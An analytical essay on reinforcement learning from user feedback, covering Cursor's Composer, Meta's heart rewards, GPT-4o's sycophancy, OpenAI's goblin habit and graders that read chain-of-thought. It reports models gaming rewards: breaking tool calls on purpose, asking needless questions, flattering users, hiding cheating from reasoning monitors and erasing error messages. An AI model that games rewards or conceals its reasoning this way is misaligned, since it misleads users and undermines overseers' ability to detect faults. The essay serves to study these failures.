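Programmers can check an output by running it, so their reactions should say more about accuracy. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next change. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key or ignores it by typing on. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company turned these choices into a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on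 average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so it pays to show one only when that chance is above 25%. Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong guesses works the same way, except that here the user's acceptance takes the place of a correct answer.

Cursor adjusts the model with a *policy gradient*, which estimates how to change the policy $\pi$ so that its average reward $J$ rises:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R(s,a)\;\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\,\right]$$

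Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is what the model did, and $R$ is the reward. Each example raises or lowers the probability of its action in proportion to the reward. The formula holds only for actions that the current policy took, so Cursor must release each new version to users before the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Assuming both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the number accepted hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If the old rate was 25% (an invented figure), 100 suggestions became 79, of which programmers still accepted about 25, while rejections fell from 75 to about 54. The model mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which makes it less distracting but doesn't show that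 it got better at predicting what programmers want.

Acceptance rates can also rise without suggestions becoming more useful. GitHub originally tuned its competing product, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. The company therefore began to count the characters that programmers accepted and then kept. It reports that a later model raised that measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. During reinforcement learning, an early version padded its code with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

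### A new version of Composer every five hours

Tab completes a few lines, while Cursor's Composer is an *agent*: it takes a written request, reads files, runs commands and edits the project. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains it on its users' reactions:

1. Users work with the current version, and the editor records what they do.
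2. Cursor condenses billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. It calculates an update to the model's weights.
4. It runs the candidate on a set of tests to look for serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the candidate, and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day and train each one on users' reactions to a recent version. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would raise the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues found a similar problem with reward models that never received new judgements.

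To measure the effect, Cursor ran a *live comparison* (also called an A/B test), in which some users get one version of a product and others get another. For Composer 1.5, it reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the project | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* how Cursor measures whether edits last and whether users are dissatisfied in live tests of the software around the model. Cursor checks what fraction of the agent's proposed changes remain after fixed periods. It also uses a language model to assess the user's replies. Moving on to the next feature counts as a good sign, and pasting an error report counts as a bad one.

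All three changes are improvements for users, but their size is hard to judge because Cursor published no starting values, sample sizes or margins of error. It also didn't state whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 10% of users had sent a dissatisfied follow-up before, a relative fall of 3.13% would leave 9.7%, while a fall of 3.13 points would leave 6.9%. The largest change, the shorter delay, isn't directly related to accuracy. Lasting edits are the most closely related of the three, because a programmer who finds a bug usually changes the code.

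The tests in step 4 could provide an independent measure. They include CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's engineers. But Naman Jain (2026) explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company builds these tasks by tracing finished code back to the request that produced it. The company treats that code as the reference solution, so the reference includes any bug the engineer overlooked.

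Composer's score on CursorBench rose from 44.2% for version 1.5 to 61.3% for version 2. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, Cursor pretrained version 2 further on code and then trained it with reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. The increase therefore can't be credited to the five-hour loop.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

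Composer has to write a *tool call* in a fixed format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the call was invalid. Composer then learned to write invalid calls for tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward.

A policy can learn from examples that its developer left out, because leaving an example out of the policy gradient has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. (Developers often subtract the average reward first, in which case a missing example counts as an average result.) Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and a broken call is left out and so counts as 0. A broken call is then better than an honest attempt on a task that the policy completes 20% of the time, where an honest attempt earns −0.6 on average, but worse on a task that it completes 80% of the time, where the average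 is 0.6.

The formula for ideal training gives an idea of how far this could go. If the policy originally breaks 2% of its calls by accident:

| Chance of completing the task | Broken calls at β = 3 | Broken calls at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 43% |
| 80% | 0.3% | 0.06% |

On hard tasks, training penalizes honest attempts, and the probability they lose must shift to other outputs. Some of it goes to the broken calls, even though none appear in the training data.

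Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. In the hypothetical example, a reward of −1 for a broken call would be enough, because the average reward for a real attempt can never be lower than that.

In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and code it didn't write could not count against it. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged further questions once the request was clear. Jackson and colleagues report that, without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped sharply. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate of edits was stable, though they didn't publish the new formula.

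Tab also receives a reward of 0 when it makes no suggestion, which Cursor intended in Tab's case. A programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing, but one who asked Composer to fix a bug still has the bug if Composer responds with a broken tool call or an unnecessary question.

Leaving out data can also cause problems in simulated training. Some researchers have excluded attempts that ran past the maximum length, reasoning that an unfinished attempt is hard to score fairly. The Composer 2 report cites one team that found this made outputs lengthen too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit from excluding overlong attempts in small trials and kept them in its data.

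### Hearts at Meta

The most detailed public study of training on users' reactions is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The team used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the company's chatbot, Meta AI. About one reply in a thousand received a heart. The team chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. That is a reason to expect training on hearts to increase users' loyalty, rather than the accuracy of replies.

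A reward model learned from a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Every reply without one counted as a negative example. Few people would give a heart to a correct answer about train times, so such an answer would usually get the same label as a bad one.

The reward model predicted user approval very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had measured among real users. But Han and colleagues found that it seemed poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone.

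The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, which came from hired raters' judgements, and they differed only in the weight of the heart reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
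| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million replies to about 1,280. For the version with less weight on hearts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million, so the true effect could be close to zero. This interval is probably too narrow because it treats every prompt as independent, although Meta assigned whole users to a version and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

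Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. Both trained versions became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and one user who typed gibberish got a farewell every time.

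Han and colleagues reported that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary. A difference of 0.25 would mean that raters preferred the original version's answer about 56% of the time. This modest loss contradicts the paper's claim that training maintained helpfulness. The team reported no test of factual accuracy for the three versions, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

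Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, while Composer had begun to ask too many, because their rewards differed. Hearts come at the end of a conversation, and a question delays that end. Composer could be penalised for its edits, and asking a question postponed them. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), an earlier chatbot study, found that rewarding any reply from the user produced the highest share of controversial messages, possibly because people respond to provocation. A signal that combined joy with the length of the conversation cut controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%. None of these rewards depended on whether the question or remark was useful to the user.

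### What live comparisons leave out

A live comparison measures what people do with a product in their own work. Because the company randomly assigns users to versions, a difference between the groups probably comes from the versions. Acceptance also depends on the user. Cursor reports that more experienced programmers accept more of its agent's code, by about 6% for each standard deviation in years of experience. Without random assignment, an increase in experienced customers could be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

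Users can only react to mistakes they notice, however. Suppose two versions of a coding agent each make 100 edits, and users keep every edit that isn't visibly wrong (the figures are invented):

| | Correct | Visibly wrong | Wrong, but nobody notices | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 15 | 5 | 85 |
| New version | 78 | 10 | 12 | 90 |

The new version is less accurate, but the share of its edits that last rises by five points and complaints probably fall. A larger comparison would only make the company more certain of the wrong conclusion, that the new version is better. Averages can also hide harm to a few people, as they did in Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users.

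The figures come from companies that sell the products and choose which comparisons to publish. Outsiders have no access to the users, the logs or the reward, so they can't repeat the tests. Cursor and Meta disclosed reward hacking in their own systems, which makes their reports more credible, but neither published its system's accuracy before and after training on users' reactions.

Cursor reported 12.5% higher accuracy from a new tool for searching code, alongside better retention and fewer dissatisfied requests. User signals and accuracy improved together, but Cursor had changed the agent's tools and hadn't trained the model to improve those signals. Such training can break the link between the signals and accuracy, as it did with Lin and colleagues' fixed records. To test for this, a company could have engineers look for bugs in a random sample of edits that users kept, from before and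 after training, without telling them which are which.

### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users makes reward hacking more likely but harder to hide. A policy that cheats in a simulated test gets a higher score, and nothing outside the test shows that the score is misleading. Real users want their work done and are "less forgiving". If the reward captures what users want, they reason, raising it must improve the model, and each attempted hack reveals a problem to fix.

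The argument is strongest for failures that obstruct the user. Someone whose agent keeps sending broken tool calls will notice that nothing is happening. Real users also bring unclear requests and unusual projects that a simulation would miss. But the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, which is in doubt. Both of Composer's hacks developed while real users were supplying feedback, because the reward didn't reflect their displeasure. Cursor says it caught the needless questions through monitoring rather than user complaints.

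Monitoring also works for simulated training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted function and recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. Cursor discovered this with agents that monitor training. In both settings, the company relied on a check separate from the reward.

Real users are also much less reliable when a failure looks like success. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study accepted many wrong programs even though they could run the code. They had minutes for each program, while a Cursor user might work with the same code for months. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a bug that appears a week later comes too late for that round of training. Cursor expects the timing of feedback to change as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result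 instead of each edit. They will give feedback less often and have more code to check each time.

Cursor has since trained a broader model, Grok 4.5, with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which acquired Cursor. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Musk calls the model "maximally truth-seeking". Cursor describes it as suited to finance and legal work as well as software, and its training data included trillions of tokens that record developers working with agents. Users have fewer ways to discover a mistake outside programming. Faulty code often produces an error message soon after someone runs it, but a lawyer who keeps a plausible, wrong paragraph in a contract may not find out until there is a dispute. Until then, the paragraph would count as a lasting edit.

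## Incidents in which feedback was introduced by accident

When Cursor discarded Composer's broken tool calls, it accidentally rewarded them, because on a hard task a missing example counted for more than a likely failure. Other developers have reported accidents of their own, in which unintended feedback entered training by five further routes:

| Route | Incident | Intended reward | What training rewarded |
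|---|---|---|---|
| The code is wrong | A GPT-2 experiment, 2019 | Cheerful text | The text raters liked least |
| A new signal outweighs an old one | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Helpful answers | Flattery and agreement |
| A reward favours an irrelevant feature | ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality | A playful style | Mentions of goblins |
| Outputs return as training data | GPT-5.5 | Good example answers | More goblins |
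| A grader sees too much | OpenAI and Anthropic models | Good answers and actions | Possibly, reasoning that looks good |

Human judgements certainly supplied the reward in the first incident and part of it in the second. In the others, the reward came partly or wholly from software, or its origin is unknown.

### A reversed sign

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful way. Raters picked the most positive of four continuations and were instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, whatever its mood. While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the continuations that raters liked least earned the highest reward. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

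A reversed reward usually produces gibberish, because reversing the whole training objective turns the penalty for distance from the original policy into a bonus, which pays the policy to abandon ordinary language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the two mistakes apparently cancelled out there:

$$r - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL} \quad\text{became}\quad -r - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

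The policy therefore continued to write fluent English, but training pushed it toward the text with the lowest reward. Under ideal training with the wrong sign, each continuation's probability is multiplied by $e^{-\beta r}$ instead of $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward. In an invented example, suppose explicit text makes up 0.1% of the original continuations and earns 4 points less than the rest. Its share then rises to 5% at $\beta = 1$, 75% at $\beta = 2$ and 99% at $\beta = 3$.

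The raters had done their job properly. Better raters would have made the outcome worse, because the reward model would have identified offensive text more reliably. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt training, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the assembly line. That would catch a failure as obvious as this one, but if the reversed reward had concerned something subtler, such as whether the evidence supports a claim, the text might not have alarmed anyone.

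The same project had a milder accident that made outputs more accurate. The team wanted summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, and told raters to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. After 60,000 human judgements, the policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. The researchers then checked 30 summaries of each kind for statements that the source did not support:

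| Model | Accurate summaries of Reddit posts | Accurate summaries of news |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained to imitate human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on human feedback | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

A sentence copied from an article usually stays true, but the models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged unrelated events. Raters preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4% for Reddit posts and 84% to 16% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters simply looked for copied sentences, which is a quick way to check accuracy. The sample is small and the researchers did the checking themselves, but the differences are large. An unintended reward can evidently improve accuracy when the raters' shortcut happens to favour true statements.

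The team noticed the shortcut too late because it collected judgements continuously during training. By the time quality checks identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. The researchers planned to switch to collecting judgements in separate batches, which leaves time to check each batch before using it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several weighted reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. In April 2025, an update to the GPT-4o model added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The addition was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but the new model flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged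 them to act impulsively.

A few days earlier, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The second statement gives a more complicated explanation. The update combined the new signal with changes to ChatGPT's memory of its users, fresher data and other adjustments. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' clicks probably contributed, because they can favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

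Changes that are harmless individually can do harm together. Suppose answers that agree with the user initially earn 0.30 less reward than answers that correct the user, and three changes raise the reward for agreement by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10 (all figures are invented). Any two of the changes still leave agreement earning less than correction, but all three put it 0.05 ahead, so training now makes agreement more common. Removing any one change would have prevented this, so singling out one as the cause would be arbitrary. Neither statement reports results for a version of the update trained without the click signal, so how much the signal contributed is unknown.

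Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. The small group of users who tried it in a live comparison also seemed to like it. Their approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI's live comparisons count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other reactions, and the update had trained the model to earn better clicks, so a model that had learned to flatter users would also have passed.

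No test that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also has experienced staff talk to each new model, and some of them reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI says nobody in these sessions explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

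OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By the weekend, people were posting examples of its absurd praise, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) describes. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The public noticed within days the flattery that the live comparison had not revealed, probably in part because people were judging screenshots of other users' conversations, where the flattery was not aimed at them.

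OpenAI promised several changes:

- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the review before each release.
- Problems of behaviour, including hallucination and deception, could block a release even when live comparisons looked good.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.
- Training would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The last of these still rewards approval, only later. Later ratings helped in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment because customers had by then found out the truth. But if ChatGPT wrongly tells someone that they won an argument, they may stay satisfied for years.

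Later newspaper reports cast some doubt on how accidental the episode was. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, the *New York Times* reported that an internal team had warned about sycophancy in a planned update, and that managers overrode the warning because they prioritized engagement. If this was the April update, the report conflicts with OpenAI's account. The Decoder also relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI trained GPT-4o updates on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers. The new click signal was therefore not the only way users' approval had shaped the model, and restoring an earlier version would not necessarily have removed that influence.

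OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. The article also describes independent research that found improvements in later models. OpenAI's figure depends on the test it chose, and a less sycophantic model does not necessarily give more correct answers.

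### A reward for goblins

ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which was meant to be playful and enthusiastic about science. OpenAI trained its models with a reward for this style. The company explains in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that the reward also favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

The first sign of the problem appeared in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, so OpenAI began to measure how often it used certain words and phrases. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins in its responses asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

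After GPT-5.4 produced a bigger increase, OpenAI looked at where the goblins appeared. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere:

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This percentage counts datasets, so it does not show how large the advantage was, but under heavy training a small advantage would have been enough to reinforce the use of these words.

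OpenAI does not say how it produced the scores for the Nerdy style, so it is unclear whether they were human feedback. They could have come from raters, from a reward model trained on raters' choices, or from a language model that compared each answer with a written description. The incident shows how a reward for style can go wrong, but it is not evidence that people like mentions of goblins.

A reward model can also favour a feature that people do not like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares the preferences of people and trained reward models on surface features such as verbosity. On average, the presence of such a feature correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences but at −0.12 with people's. The researchers created pairs of answers that isolated one feature at a time and trained the reward models further on these pairs. This reduced the average mismatch with human preferences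 by 6.9%, but much of it remained.

A single goblin metaphor may also deserve its high score. The reward is based on one answer at a time, so it cannot reflect the use of the same metaphor in thousands of other answers. Max Spero, co-founder of Pangram, which detects AI-written text, described this problem to *Wired*, saying that developers do not know how to tell a model that good writing stops being good when it repeats the same device ten times (reprinted in Futurism's *Don't Fall*).

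OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data.

### How the goblins outlived the reward

The reward applied only when the model received the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI attributes this to transfer. A model uses the same parameters for every personality, so what it learns under one can change how it writes under another.

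A model's outputs can also become training examples for the next model. If the earlier model learned to mention goblins, some of the examples mention them, and the new model learns the habit without receiving the original reward. Imitation alone would roughly preserve the rate of goblin mentions in the examples. The rate can grow if developers choose the examples with a reward that favours goblins, or if the new model later goes through similar reinforcement learning.

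OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI searched the answers that GPT-5.5 had learned to imitate and found many that contained the two words. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become habitual, but most mentions of frogs were relevant. OpenAI did not measure how much of the increase came from these examples and how much from transfer.

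OpenAI added an instruction to Codex because it was too late to remove the habit from GPT-5.5's training. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request.

Mentions of goblins are easy to trace because the word is rare and a program can count it. A habit of overstating certainty could spread in the same way, but it would be harder to trace because no single word identifies it. Sycophancy may have spread to Yang and colleagues' small models this way.

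### Graders that read the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text can reveal information missing from the answer, as GPT-5.2's did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It also warns that this safeguard may be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

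Developers therefore try not to reward or punish what a model writes in its reasoning. Suppose a policy can earn 1 point by writing code that works only for the cases in the test, while an honest attempt earns 0.2 on average. A grader who reads the reasoning subtracts 1 point if the policy mentions the trick (the values are invented):

| What the policy does | Reward if nobody grades the reasoning | Reward if a grader reads it |
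|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

Both rewards encourage cheating. If nobody grades the reasoning, leaving the cheating out of it doesn't increase the reward, so a developer who reads the reasoning can still discover the trick and repair the test. With the grader, the policy earns the most by cheating without mentioning it, so training removes the evidence the developer would need. The assistant in Lang and colleagues' example similarly removed evidence from its log by hiding error messages.

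In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning of several models to graders. These graders were language models rather than people, and each read a record of the policy's actions and gave a score that fed into its reward. OpenAI discovered the mistake after it built a system to detect such exposure automatically and ran it on past training. It shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published its assessment in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For one of the models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of training attempts.

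OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores. A test of how much the models' reasoning reveals gave about the same results throughout the affected training. The company also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no difference on this test.

Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the exposure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is that these measurements could miss small or narrow effects. For example, if a policy mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered its score only then, the penalty would apply to 15 in a million of all attempts. The average score would hardly change, but the policy might learn to stop mentioning the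 goal, and the general test might miss this. OpenAI had also deliberately graded reasoning in experiments, most of which affected more samples than the accidents had, and the properties it examined did not change. Redwood Research found this persuasive for those properties, but noted that rare admissions might disappear after less training.

Anthropic had reported a similar error a month earlier, in a risk assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model. In about 8% of training episodes, the code that calculated the reward had access to the model's reasoning. This code sometimes included preference models, a kind of reward model. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly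 changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier such exposures at Anthropic. The one in Claude Opus 4 seems to have resulted from confusion about whether the company wanted to avoid grading the reasoning at all. In Opus 4.6, a separate technical error affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

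The post argues that someone could have found the largest error in a few hours by reading exactly what the reward code received in 100 random cases. The arithmetic supports this, but a sample of that size would not reliably find the smaller errors:

| Share of training affected | Chance that 100 random cases include at least one |
|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% |
| 1.5% | 78% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

Redwood Research suggests an automatic test for rare errors. A program changes only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward code has access to the reasoning. A program can run this test on far more cases than a person can read.

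The exposure matters for accuracy because developers may lose a way to tell when a correct-looking answer came from a shortcut. None of these disclosures shows that the models became less accurate.

### How often this happens

These reports are not enough to estimate how often such accidents happen. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, and withdrew one update within days. One in five is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate, because nobody outside the company knows what unintended changes the other updates contained. The number of reward signals that developers tried without an accident is also unknown.

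The reported cases are probably unrepresentative, because developers are likely to miss more of the accidents that please users than of those that annoy them. If, hypothetically, ten accidents annoy users and ten please them, and developers discover 90% of the first kind but only 10% of the second, the public record would contain nine annoying accidents and one pleasing one. Flattery became a scandal because it was so crude that people laughed at it. A model that agreed with its users slightly more often, in a pleasant and natural tone, might have kept its good ratings and stayed in use.

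Automatic monitoring has a similar weakness. Anthropic tested part of its own system on realistic examples of reward hacking and found that it detected about 90% of them often enough to rate the problem as severe. It did not reliably detect a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it. That kind of accident lowers accuracy directly and produces no error message or strange word.

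Outsiders can seldom tell when a developer has introduced feedback by accident. In its post on Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward calculation. Soon afterwards, OpenAI disclosed that it had not always done so.

Even developers find it hard to confirm what caused these incidents. To measure what a signal contributed, a developer would have to train the model again without it, which is expensive for a large model. Among the recent incidents, OpenAI reports such a rerun only for GPT-5.4 Instant. It bases its explanations of the flattery and the goblins on what its staff found when they investigated afterward.

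OpenAI's scan for exposed reasoning comes closest to a count of these incidents, because it covered past training whether or not anyone had complained. A similar scan could take a random sample of reward signals and compare what each was meant to reward with what it scored highly. The results would be most useful if the company published the signals that passed as well as those that failed.
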